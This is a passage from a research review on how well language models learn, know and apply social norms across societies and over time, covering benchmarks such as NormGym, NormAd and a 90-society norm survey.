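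On SafeWorld, an outside benchmark, an average of 43% of the normative claims in each reply matched the reference norms when the norm-writing model had no special training. The share rose to 49% with three examples in that model's prompt and to 53% after full training. Three examples can't teach a model the world's customs, so well over half of the improvement probably came from showing it what a good answer looks like. When people rated replies to 50 of the questions, they slightly preferred the version with three examples to the trained one, 48% to 46%. Zhang and colleagues show that training helps, but not that it helps with societies missing from the training data.

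### An earlier result from classifiers

Transfer between cultures can also do harm. *Cross-Cultural Transfer Learning for Chinese Offensive Language Detection* (2023) tested whether data from other cultures help a model recognise offensive Chinese. The data hurt transfer to differing degrees, which the researchers attributed to biases specific to each culture. The results were more promising when the model could also learn from a few examples.

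Models have improved so much since 2023 that the size of the effect is now mainly of historical interest. The study also changed language and culture together, and it used English data to represent the whole West, which the researchers themselves call too vague. But it is still plausible that the harm arises because offensiveness depends heavily on particular words and on which groups people insult. These vary more between societies than norms such as not laughing in a library. A dataset of norm violations that relies on forms of address could have the same problem.

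### Invented norms

Researchers who test a model on a real society can't be sure what it had already learned about that society. If a model gives good advice about Malaysia after training on Korean norms, the reason may be that its earlier training data included a lot about Malaysia. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using made-up norms.

NormGym is a simulated grid world with places such as a café or a clothing shop. The model controls a newcomer who has to complete errands, such as ordering at the counter and leaving, among five to nine other people. A hidden norm applies to everyone. It might forbid leaving by the bottom door, or require the queue to bend left. Characters can break the norm, but a red cross visible to everyone then appears over the offender.

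The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café, acting, watching and updating a written guess about the norm. The guess is then frozen, and the model has to complete new errands in the café and in a place it hasn't seen. In every test, the shortest route breaks the norm. A test counts as a joint success if the model finishes its errands without breaking the norm.

Claude Opus 5, the strongest model in the study, managed this in 55% of tests in the café and 51% in new places. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44% in the café, but 91% when the researchers told it the norm. The norm was therefore much harder to work out than to follow. The models learned mostly from their own violations and hardly at all from watching others behave correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol once concluded that it had to keep its distance from members of another group. It kept this conclusion while others broke the supposed rule 173 times without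 a penalty, and revised it only when it received a penalty itself. Human participants said they relied much more on watching others.

The models also produced norms that did not exist. In Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% of the rules were nonexistent restrictions. A chatbot that made the same error could tell a newcomer to an office to avoid things that nobody there minds.

### Training on 33 norms and testing on 17

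NormGym has 50 norms in four families: where people may go (12), how or when they may move (11), how they queue (16), and who gets which seat or door (11). To find out whether training helps with unfamiliar norms, Li, Zhang and colleagues used 33 for training and held out 17. They trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on each family separately and tested it on the held-out norms of the same family. There were four training tasks:

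| Training task | What the model has to do | Joint success on held-out norms | Errands completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Norm selection | Pick the hidden norm from a list | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Compliant action | Choose a move that the norm allows | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Norm judgment | Decide whether someone else's move breaks the norm | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Action and judgment | Both of the previous two tasks | 13.7% | 44.1% |

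Each of the 17 norms had three café tests, so 13.7% is seven successes out of 51. The untrained model had none. Training on both tasks together probably helped, but there are too few results to rank the other tasks.

Comparing the last two columns again separates learning the format from learning the norms. Training on compliant actions nearly doubled the share of errands the model completed, but joint success rose by only one test. The model became better at getting around the café without learning how to find out what people there expect, and it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

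Held-out norms from the same family are similar to the training norms. A model might train on a queue that bends one way and be tested on one that zigzags. This is like moving to a country where people queue differently, having already learned that queues have rules. Some real transfer between cultures works this way. For example, a model that has learned Korean forms of address has already learned that titles can depend on rank, and needs only the details for the next country. But nobody tested whether training on queues helps with seats, which would be closer to moving from rules about apologies to rules about gifts.

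NormGym can therefore show whether a model can learn a norm it could not have known, and on this evidence even strong models do so unreliably. It can't show how well a model would do in a real society that its training data left out, because real norms are easier to learn in some ways and harder in others. It helps that people in most societies rank behaviour in much the same order, and that the model has usually read about the place. But real people seldom object at once and in public. The manager who finds an apology too breezy may say nothing, and colleagues may disagree about whether anything was wrong with it.

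### Learning real norms through conversation

*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) comes closer to everyday use because it uses real norms and actual dialogue. A small model talks to a character from China, France, Japan, New Zealand or Saudi Arabia and tries to get something from them. A larger model plays the character, who grants the request only if the small model behaves properly by local standards, and who doesn't explain those standards. A judge then scores the small model from −1 for a violation to 1 for full compliance. In the most successful method, the small model writes notes on what it has learned after each conversation and reads them before the next.

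The best small model, Gemma4-E4B, averaged 0.13 without notes and 0.34 when retested on the same scenarios with its notes. On new scenarios from the same culture, the notes raised its score by 0.12, so some of them were general enough to apply beyond the original scenarios. For another model, Qwen3-8B, the gain on new scenarios was half as large, and there was no gain for Saudi Arabia.

The researchers also tried 15 scenarios with a character of unknown culture and reversed norms, such as showing special respect to children instead of seniors. The notes raised Gemma's average from −0.42 to −0.03. Since the model could not have learned these norms beforehand, it must have learned something from the conversations or the scores, though its responses still broke the norms about as often as they followed them.

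Liu and colleagues kept each culture's notes separate. Giving the model its notes on Japan before a conversation in China or France would have shown whether those notes help there or make the model treat everyone as Japanese.

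## How well models know the differences between societies

A dialogue system may not need labelled conversations from Malaysia if its model has already learned Malaysian manners from the web. Researchers can test for such knowledge without dialogues by asking a model how people in a society would rate a behaviour and comparing its answer with survey results.

Models estimate Americans' average ratings of everyday behavior more accurately than most Americans do. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, using ratings from the 2023 repeat of Price and Bouffard's study. They asked each model for the average rating that Americans would give each of 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variance in the real averages. Even when its estimates were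 rounded, because participants could only give whole numbers, GPT-4.5 was closer to the average than 553 of the 555 participants. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat between 96% and 99% of them.

The comparison favoured the models, because they predicted an average while participants gave their own opinions. Someone who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus would count as inaccurate. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), therefore asked 320 people to estimate the average too. Six models were still clearly more accurate than the average person. People often gave extreme ratings even when they were estimating what everyone thought.

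However, models tend to make the same mistakes. All four models in the 2025 study overestimated how acceptable Americans find kissing at the cinema and underestimated how acceptable they find mumbling there. Averaging several models' estimates therefore helps little, whereas averaging people's estimates helps a lot because people err in different directions. Agreement among three models about a norm is only slightly better evidence than one model's answer.

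### The same test in 90 societies

A model that accurately estimates Americans' ratings may not know how other societies differ from them. Eriksson and colleagues tested this with the GSEN's 150 scenarios and 90 societies. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating that people from a named society would give a scenario, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5, and to reply with only a number. Each model answered five times for every combination of society and scenario, or about 67,000 times in total. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all since released newer models.

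The researchers queried GPT-5 first, without any hypotheses. Based on its results, they predicted that models would make societies look too similar and would distinguish societies better on behaviour that people find vulgar. They registered both predictions in April 2026, before querying the other three models, and both held for all three.

The study measures accuracy in three ways. Let h(s, k) be the survey's average rating of scenario k in society s, and m(s, k) the model's estimate of that average.

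Within-society correlation of s = correlation of m(s, k) with h(s, k) across all scenarios k

Between-society correlation of k = correlation of m(s, k) with h(s, k) across all societies s

Compression ratio of k = standard deviation of m(s, k) across societies ÷ standard deviation of h(s, k) across societies

The within-society correlation is high if the model correctly ranks one society's scenarios from unacceptable to acceptable. The between-society correlation is high if the model correctly ranks the societies from strict to permissive on one scenario. A compression ratio below 1 means the model understates the differences between societies. The researchers averaged the within-society correlation over societies and the other two measures over scenarios.

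A model can do very well on the within-society correlation and fail completely on the between-society correlation, as this invented example shows. Each cell gives the survey's average followed by the model's estimate.

| Scenario | Society A | Society B | Society C | Between-society correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in a park | 2.0, 1.9 | 1.6, 1.5 | 1.2, 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Eating on a bus | 0.8, 0.0 | 0.2, 0.6 | −0.4, 0.3 | −0.5 |
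| Laughing in a library | −0.8, −1.2 | −1.6, −1.4 | −1.2, −1.6 | 0.5 |
| Arguing at a funeral | −2.2, −2.1 | −1.8, −2.2 | −2.0, −2.3 | −0.5 |
| Within-society correlation | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | |

The model orders the four scenarios correctly in every society, with a within-society correlation of 0.98. But its between-society correlations average zero, and its compression ratio is 0.5 on every scenario. Society C is the strictest about eating on a bus, but the model's estimates rank Society A as the strictest. If a rating below zero counts as a violation, eating on a bus breaks a norm in Society C, but a visitor relying on the model would think it is fine.

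The real results look much like the invented ones.

| Model | Within-society correlation | Between-society correlation | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

A model can have high within-society correlations without knowing how societies differ, because societies mostly rank the scenarios in the same order. Mälardalen University says of the survey that societies' similarities are much greater than their differences. A model that gave all 90 societies the world average would score well on this measure, even though its compression ratio would be zero.

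The four models varied their answers by society, but less than half as much as the survey averages vary, and often in the wrong direction. A between-society correlation of 0.3 means the estimates account for only about 9% of the variance between societies. Sampling noise in the survey explains a small part of these shortfalls. Correcting for noise, including inconsistency in the models' answers, raised the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40. Correcting the survey's spread for noise raised the compression ratios (the models' spread divided by the survey's) to between 0.47 and 0.54.

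The models understated the differences between countries but exaggerated those between situations, such as a park and a funeral. Within a society, their ratings were spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely across scenarios as people's were, so general caution about extreme ratings doesn't explain why they understated the differences between countries. The models also made people seem stricter than they are, by 0.2 to 0.6 points on average.

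The American result doesn't extend to the world as a whole. On average across societies, GPT-5's estimates were closer to a society's mean ratings than those of 55% of the society's respondents. In the society where it did worst, the figure was 5%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 82%, although it had the lowest between-society correlation. The percentage depends mostly on how well a model estimates the general level of the ratings and the order that societies share.

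It is unclear whether the models lack the knowledge or fail to use it when they have to reply with a bare number. The researchers tried asking directly how appropriate a behaviour is in the named society, and tried a scale from 0 to 100, but compression stayed well below 1 for every model. Some reasoning before the answer doesn't seem to be enough either. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned before they answered, but GPT-5's between-society correlation was only slightly higher than those of the two models that didn't. A model that could look up each country's customs might do better.

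### Better on kissing than on talking

The average between-society correlation combines some fairly good results with some very poor ones. These are GPT-5's figures for eight of the 15 behaviours, each averaged over the ten situations.

| Behaviour | Between-society correlation | Share of moral concerns that were about vulgarity |
|---|---|---|
| Kissing | 0.62 | 55% |
| Flirting | 0.58 | 46% |
| Cursing | 0.42 | 46% |
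| Listening to music on headphones | 0.31 | 10% |
| Laughing | 0.28 | 16% |
| Arguing | 0.16 | 15% |
| Reading a newspaper | 0.11 | 8% |
| Talking | 0.07 | 13% |

The other models had similar strengths and weaknesses. The partial correlation between vulgarity and accuracy was still about 0.5 when Eriksson and colleagues controlled for how much societies differ on each scenario. Societies differ more over kissing, which could make those differences easier to predict, but this does not fully explain the pattern. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people also write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour. For example, travel guides often warn visitors about kissing in public but seldom mention reading a newspaper at work.

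This explanation is tentative because it rests on only 15 behaviours. Kissing and flirting are also closely related, so their high correlations may have a cause unrelated to vulgarity in general. The researchers removed each behaviour in turn to check that no single one was responsible, but this always left at least one of the two in the data.

If the explanation is right, models should know the famous differences in conversational manners, such as Korean honorifics, much better than the ones nobody writes about. Whether Mina should mention the server in her apology is probably a difference nobody writes about. A test of well-known customs would then overestimate how well a model handles ordinary conversation.

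### Are models more accurate about richer countries?

Critics often say that language models are most accurate about rich Western countries. The GSEN comparison seems at first to confirm this. After the researchers removed each society's overall strictness, the models' errors were smaller for more developed societies, with correlations of −0.52 to −0.77 between error and the Human Development Index.

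But the models' estimates may fit more developed societies better for reasons unrelated to knowledge. People in these societies tend to spread their ratings more widely across scenarios, and their norms are closer to the world average. The models give widely spread ratings to every society, so their estimates will fit more developed societies better by default. When the researchers adjusted for both properties, the standardised effect of development shrank to between −0.17 and +0.15. Development and the spread of ratings are strongly correlated (0.71), so the data cannot fully separate their effects.

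A regional comparison also counts against a simple Western advantage in the models' accuracy. The researchers measured how much of a society's departures from the world average the models' estimates reproduced. The share was 18% to 29% for Western societies and 26% to 44% for Asian ones. The Asian figures are imprecise, but if the models were most accurate about the West, the Western figures should have been higher. The same check would be useful for other research, such as the study of moral values described by PsyPost, in which AI estimates were far off for non-Western populations.

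Users in poorer countries get worse answers, whatever the cause. The within-society correlation was 0.86 to 0.91 in the West and 0.76 to 0.79 in Africa. The remedy depends on the cause. If the main problem is that models apply one pattern of ratings everywhere, more text about African customs may do little to help.

### Asking in the local language

The researchers asked their main questions in English. To test whether this made the models less accurate, they repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the language of each society's survey. The between-society correlations rose by between 0.04 and 0.12. The compression ratios rose from 0.41–0.47 to 0.58–0.82, so the societies looked more different from one another than they had in English.

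Some of this extra variation could come from the language of the prompt. If a model gives lower numbers whenever the prompt is in Turkish, Turkey will look stricter for reasons unrelated to Turkish norms. To check this, Eriksson and colleagues asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages, so models estimated German norms in Turkish as well as in German.

When the prompts used each country's own language instead of English, the spread of Claude Opus 4.6's estimates rose from 0.41 to 0.80 of the surveyed spread. But the proportion of each surveyed difference that appeared in its estimates hardly changed, at 0.40 in English and 0.41 in the local languages. More than half of the extra spread also appeared when the prompts for all four countries used the same non-English language. Among the other three models, the proportion rose for two and fell for one, and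 none of these changes was clearly larger than chance would produce. A chatbot may therefore give answers that are more distinctively Turkish, but no more accurate, when a user writes in Turkish.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, so differences in translation can't explain why their ratings differ. None of the four models reproduced the difference. If a model's estimates had matched the survey, they would have differed by one point for each point of difference between the two countries. Instead they differed by −0.02 to 0.10 points in English and by −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic. Sampling noise in the survey would lower these figures somewhat, but it could reduce them to nearly zero only if the two countries hardly differed. The prompts also named the country, which gave the models more information than a chatbot has when its only clue is that the user writes in Arabic.

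### The society a model assumes

Users often don't mention where they are. When the researchers left the society out of the question, three of the four models gave answers closest to the ones they had given for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to the ones it had given for Australia, with the United States second.

These default answers are closer to how the models describe Americans than to how Americans answered the survey. Of the 90 societies surveyed, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest to the defaults. An American user who gives no location may therefore also get somewhat inaccurate advice.

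Arif and colleagues found a similar default inside three smaller models. They measured how much naming a country in the prompt changed each model's internal state (the numbers it computes as it reads) just before it began to answer. Naming the United States changed the state least in all three models, as if the prompt had already mentioned it. The more a country's name changed the state, the more it improved the model's advice about that country, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65.

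The default also affected the models' advice. When the prompt named no country, their answers matched the documented norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country narrowed the gap to 7–9 points. Adding the user's country to the prompt is therefore worthwhile, though the GSEN results show it is far from sufficient.

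### Did the models describe the wrong people?

Most GSEN participants were students, but the main prompt was about people in general. If Ethiopian students differ from other Ethiopians, a model's answers could be accurate for Ethiopia and still not match the survey.

The close match between students' averages and the full sample's is a weak reply because the two groups are largely the same people. Eriksson and colleagues also ran a better test, asking GPT-5 about university students in 54 societies and comparing its answers with ratings from students only. The new wording changed GPT-5's estimates considerably, but the between-society correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

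Even this doesn't fully answer the objection, because GPT-5 might be less accurate about students than about the general public, on whom there is more text. A nationally representative survey of everyday norms would settle the question, and the researchers agree that it would be a stronger test.

A rough calculation suggests that the sample is only a small part of the problem. It assumes that the GSEN's averages for everyday norms would correlate with those of a representative survey at 0.75, near the low end of the figures for broad values, and that the samples' errors are unrelated to the models'. A model that predicted the general public's averages perfectly would then have a between-society correlation of about 0.75 with the GSEN. The actual models' correlations with the general public would be about 0.31 to 0.44, compared with 0.23 to 0.33 with the GSEN, so they would still miss most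 of the differences between societies.

### Knowing a norm and applying it

A model that gives bad advice about Egypt may not know the Egyptian norm, or it may know the norm but misapply it. *NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark designed to distinguish the two. It has about 2,600 short stories on etiquette in 75 countries, which GPT-4 wrote from the Cultural Atlas. The model being tested must classify a character's behaviour as acceptable, unacceptable or neither.

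In one story, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model gets this story with one of three kinds of context.

| Context | What the model reads | What a correct answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rule | Guests should leave a little food to show appreciation | Applying the rule to Michael |
| Country and value | Egypt, and appreciation for the host's effort | Working out the rule from a hint, then applying it |
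| Country | Egypt | Recalling the rule without help, then applying it |

A model that does well when given the rule but badly when given only the country can apply norms but hasn't learned the norm in question. Detecting violations in NormDial resembles the condition where the model is given the rule.

In 2024, the best models scored between 51% and 56% when they were given only the country. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a corrected version of the benchmark.

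| Model | Explicit rule | Country and value | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.5% | 62.6% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.8% | 71.5% | 65.3% |

Singh and colleagues found that much of the models' apparent ignorance of individual countries in the last column comes from the benchmark itself. For 30% of the stories, the correct answer is "neither" because the rule has nothing to do with what happens. In one of these, Maria greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving, but the rule is about dressing neatly. A model given the rule can identify it as irrelevant. If the model is given only the word "Peru", which the benchmark attached to the story incidentally, the sensible answer is that Maria behaved well, but the benchmark counts that as wrong.

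Given only the country, Gemini 3.8 Flash got none of these stories right and GPT-5.6 Luna got 1%. Their scores on the remaining stories work out at 94% and 80%. The researchers also tested the models on these stories with only "yes" and "no" as options. GPT-5.6 Luna then accepted 40% of the violations when given only the country, but 3% when given the rule. It can apply the norms but often fails to supply them itself, either because it lacks the knowledge or because it doesn't use it. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted only 8% of violations without the rule. Both models rejected few acceptable actions, so their main error is being too lenient. On the GSEN, however, models underestimated how acceptable people find behaviour.

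Gemini's 94% on NormAd can be consistent with between-society correlations of about 0.3 on the GSEN, because the two studies tested different models and their tests measure different things. NormAd uses customs that people tend to write down, taken from a public website that may have been in the models' training data. Many of these customs are also widely shared. In one story set in Egypt, a woman greets everyone before sitting down, which a model could approve of without knowing anything about Egypt. Because each story comes with only one country, NormAd can't show whether a model would correctly change its answer for another. Researchers could test this by giving models the same story with several countries, including some where the correct answer is different.

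### When the prompt states a false norm

Stating a norm in the prompt helps only if the norm is true, and it may be false if it comes from a user's guess, an outdated website or a dataset made for another country. Arif and colleagues tested how false norms affect open-ended answers to their Cultural Atlas scenarios.

| Information in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
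| Country | 58% | 63% | 75% |
| Country and true norm | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| Country and false norm | 18% | 16% | 43% |

The figures are the share of answers that matched the documented norm. The models were much less accurate when given a false norm than when given only the country's name. In most cases they repeated the false norm as fact and presented their advice as the local custom.

The models kept the correct knowledge even when a false norm led them to answer wrongly. The researchers selected scenarios that Llama and Gemma answered correctly from the country alone, then added a false norm to the prompt. Accuracy fell to 26% for Llama and 18% for Gemma. When the researchers left the norm in the prompt but blocked the models from using those words while writing an answer, accuracy rose to 89% and 86%. Blocking the norm helped much less on scenarios that the models had got wrong from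 the start, which suggests that it restored existing knowledge rather than adding new knowledge.

Naming the country in a false norm made Llama and Gemma more likely to follow it, perhaps because a custom tied to a specific place sounds more credible. The norm's apparent source had an even larger effect. The models gave the correct answer 5% to 8% of the time when the prompt attributed the false norm to a guide to local customs, compared with 43% to 91% when the user expressed doubt about it.

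Fine-tuning on countries' norms made this problem worse unless the training included false norms. Without them, Qwen's accuracy with a false norm fell from 41% to 15% on the countries it had trained on.

These models are fairly small, and larger ones may be less likely to follow whatever norms they are given. If they aren't, a chatbot in Malaysia could give worse advice with American norms in its prompt than with none. It might follow the American rule even if it could otherwise have described the Malaysian custom correctly, particularly if the prompt presented the rule as reliable local guidance.

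### How much a person's country explains

All of these tests treat a country as having one set of norms. Wightman, Bied and De Bie examined how much that leaves out in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026). They used the European Social Survey of 2023–2024, which covers 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked ten models the survey's questions on values and opinions without naming a country, then scored from 0 to 1 how close each respondent's answers were to each model's.

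The models were closest to people in Scandinavia and central Europe and furthest from people in some Balkan and Baltic countries. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was 0.09. The largest gap for any trait other than country was 0.05, between Protestants and both Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. The models were also closer to richer and more educated people.

Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in people's scores, depending on the model. Fifteen other traits, including age, education, income and religion, together explained about as much. Country and these traits combined explained 28% to 43%. The gaps between countries hardly changed when the researchers reweighted each country's sample to have the same mix of people, so they were not due to the populations' differences in these traits.

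The result depends on the questions, since country explained much less for most of the models on a narrower set of 21 questions about personal values. The broader set includes opinions on public issues, which may reflect a country's politics and media. Results for workplace manners might resemble those for either set. The study measures how closely a model's default answers resemble a person's, so it doesn't show whether the model could predict what Bulgarians think if asked to.

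Differences within countries are a reason to be careful about who labels norms in dialogue. The raters for NormGenesis were graduate students, and the European results suggest that models' default opinions are closest to those of highly educated people. If the same is true of manners, a model could agree more with student annotators in Seoul than with the people in Mina's office.

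## Whether models track change in norms and values

A model that knows little about how societies differ could still help to keep a dataset up to date within one of them. If it knew how American manners had changed since 2003, a developer could use it to find the labels from that year that no longer hold. To test for such knowledge, researchers ask a model for a society's ratings today and at an earlier date, then compare the difference with the change that surveys measured. For a scenario k, with h as the survey's average rating and m as the model's estimate:

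Measured change = h(k, now) − h(k, then)

Estimated change = m(k, now) − m(k, then)

A model can be accurate at both dates and still miss the change, as in this invented example for one society.

| Scenario | Survey: 2003, 2023 | Model: 2003, 2023 | Measured change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in a park | 1.9, 1.9 | 1.8, 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Crying on a bus | −0.4, 0.2 | −0.2, 0.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
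| Flirting at work | −0.8, −1.2 | −1.1, −0.9 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Arguing at a funeral | −2.0, −2.2 | −2.2, −2.0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

The model's estimates correlate with the survey at 0.99 or more in both years and are only 0.2 points off on average, but the correlation between the estimated and measured changes is exactly zero. The best and worst scenarios are about four points apart, so small errors hardly affect the order. The changes over twenty years are at most 0.6 points, so such errors at each date are enough to hide them. A developer who relied on this model would relax the labels on flirting at work, although people had become stricter about it.

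### Twenty years of everyday norms

Eriksson and colleagues ran this test on the 26 societies and 120 scenarios that appear in both the GSEN and the survey Gelfand's team conducted in 2000–2003. They asked the same four models to estimate each society's average ratings today and the ratings its people would have given in about 2003. For today's ratings, the models' within-society correlations on these scenarios were between 0.87 and 0.91, but the models were far worse at estimating the change since 2003. The correlations in the table are across scenarios, with each scenario's change averaged over the 26 societies.

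| Model | Correlation with measured change: all scenarios, without headphones | Direction right: all scenarios, without headphones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.24, −0.08 | 52%, 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00, −0.09 | 46%, 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.23, 0.01 | 50%, 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46, 0.35 | 65%, 62% |
| Always guessing "more permissive" | | 56%, 51% |

Three of the four models got the direction right less often than someone who guessed "more permissive" every time.

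The researchers reported results with and without the ten scenarios about listening to music on headphones because earlier work had already documented the change in attitudes toward headphones. Without those scenarios, the correlations for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell to about zero. Anyone who knows that headphones have become common could guess that people mind them less, so a model could have produced the original correlations with little knowledge of norms. People's ratings of crying rose even more than their ratings of headphones, and no new device explains that rise. If the models had known about it, their correlations would probably have stayed well above zero.

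Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates seem to partly reflect other changes, but they were much too small. Without the headphones scenarios, each extra point of measured change added only 0.08 points to its estimate. Within a single society, the correlation between its estimates and measured change averaged just 0.09, so it would be little help to someone updating a dataset about Turkey, for example. Sampling noise lowers this correlation, because each society's measured change is based on far fewer answers than the average across all 26.

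Noise is a poor explanation for the near-zero correlations in the table, because the measured changes were fairly consistent across societies. Differences in how the two surveys were run could explain some of the shortfall, but probably not most of it.

The three newer models' estimates of change also differed from one another, with pairwise correlations of only 0.19 to 0.49. Models make many of the same mistakes about Americans' current norms, presumably because they were trained on similar text. Their disagreement about the past suggests that they learned little about it from that text. GPT-5 missed most of the change even though it reasoned before answering.

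### Forty countries on a map of values

Models might track values such as religiosity more easily than manners, because people write more about such values. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared four models with WVS results from 1999 to 2023. The data cover 40 countries, each surveyed in three or four waves, for a total of 134 combinations of country and wave.

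The researchers used ten questions, about topics such as the importance of God, abortion, national pride and trust in other people, to place each country on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. The models estimated what share of a country's adults would choose each answer, and the researchers placed those estimates on the same map.

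Snapshot alignment, in their terms, is how close a model places a country to its latest surveyed position. Change alignment is how well the model reproduces the country's path across the map, including its direction, length and any reversals.

| Model | Average distance from the latest survey | Share of the real movement reproduced, in 10 countries with a steady direction | Timing score | Reversals reproduced, out of 6 |
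|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.15 | 56% | 0.12 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.18 | 45% | 0.09 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.19 | 58% | 0.05 | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.24 | 68% | 0.00 | 0 |

The snapshots were good. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map, and when the researchers didn't name a country, the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units from the truth. Some of this accuracy may come from training on text about the WVS, whose results are public and widely discussed. Errors were largest for Thailand, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, and smallest for Iran. Since there is plenty of Japanese and Korean text online, the amount of text alone doesn't explain which countries the models get wrong.

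Of the 36 countries that moved noticeably, the models also moved 83% to 92% in roughly the right direction, meaning within 90 degrees of the actual direction. But nearly all the countries became more secular and more inclined to self-expression, so a model could score well by moving every country that way.

Daryani and colleagues therefore tested whether the models placed each change in the right order. Suppose a country first became more secular and later more tolerant. If a model has the order right, its steps will match the surveys better in their original order than when swapped. Each match is scored from −1 (opposite direction) to 1 (same direction), and the timing score is the difference between the two matches. It was clearly above zero for Gemini, barely above zero for Claude, and indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.5 and Qwen. Most of the countries have only two steps to swap,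 which makes the test weak. In the 14 countries with three steps, the scores rose to 0.20 for Gemini, 0.16 for Claude and 0.10 for GPT-5.5, but Qwen still showed no sign of tracking the timing. A different version of Gemini also did best on everyday norms.

All four models understated how far countries moved. For countries that changed steadily, such as Germany, Brazil and Turkey, they reproduced about half to two-thirds of the distance. However, they exaggerated the movement of the four countries that had hardly changed, including Russia and Colombia, though four are too few to establish a pattern.

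Reversals were the hardest changes for the models to reproduce. In India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe, values moved one way and then turned back. The researchers counted a reversal as reproduced if the model turned by at least 120 degrees at the right wave and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. The models met both criteria in four of 24 cases. In three others, they turned sharply enough but moved too little. Claude, for example, turned almost all the way round for Zimbabwe but covered only 19% of the distance. Even the seven sharp turns are weak evidence of knowledge, because if each step had pointed in a random direction, a third of the turns, or eight of the 24, would have been that sharp.

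The study measures broad values, not manners, and a country could become more secular without people changing how they apologise to a manager. But it covers more countries than the test of everyday norms, and in both, models describe the present much better than the changes that led to it.

### Which year a model describes by default

Few users tell a chatbot the year when they ask for advice on manners, so the period a model describes by default matters. When Daryani and colleagues named only the country, the models' answers were on average closest to the latest survey and further from each older one. The latest survey was the closest for 36% of countries with Claude, 42% with GPT-5.5, 56% with Gemini and 58% with Qwen. The closest survey was on average 4.5 years (Gemini) to 7.0 years (Claude) older than the latest one.

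Any error in placing a country can only increase the models' apparent lag of five or so years. The lag can never be negative, because there is no later survey for a model to match. Picking a survey at random would give the latest one for 30% of the countries and an average lag of roughly eight years. Claude's figures are not much better, so its placements may be imprecise rather than old.

Outdated information alone can't explain the direction of the models' errors. Most countries moved towards self-expression, so a model with outdated information should place them too close to survival values. Three models erred in the opposite direction, and Gemini showed no bias. On the axis from traditional to secular values, three models placed countries slightly too close to the traditional end, as expected if their information were outdated, but Qwen placed them too close to the secular end.

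An earlier study, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025), looked at models' own opinions instead of their knowledge of particular countries. It compared models' answers to 75 questions with people's answers in the three most recent WVS waves, which run from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both matched the latest wave best.

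This is some evidence that models' default opinions are recent, but the method favoured that result. The researchers used the latest wave to select only countries whose opinions the model matched about as well as the worldwide average did. Some of those countries will have qualified partly by chance, which would not improve the model's match with earlier waves. Testing all the countries, or selecting them by an earlier wave, would show how much of the result depends on the selection.

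### Why models might miss change

Undated training text could be one reason the models underestimate change. Web pages about Japanese office manners seldom specify which decade they describe, and many repeat older pages. A model that learns from them may blend several periods, then adjust its answer only slightly when someone asks about 2003. This wouldn't explain why the models sometimes get the direction of a country's change wrong.

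**An uneven supply of text** could also affect how well models track change. Liu and colleagues suggest that models match recent opinion because the internet and social media have produced so much recent text, and because the people who rate models' answers during training hold today's views. If so, models should be less accurate about 2003 than about 2023. Testing this means comparing their errors at each date, because a correlation between changes combines the errors from both.

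**A stereotype of steady liberalisation** would lead a model to predict that every society is becoming more tolerant at about the same pace. Qwen fits this pattern best. It moved countries the furthest, did not capture the timing of changes, and its predicted direction never turned by more than 99 degrees where a country had reversed. But the stereotype can't fully explain the results for everyday norms. A model that always predicted more permissive norms would have got the direction right in 56% of scenarios. None of the four models scored exactly that, so they must all have predicted stricter norms for some scenarios, and three of them often did so for the wrong scenarios.

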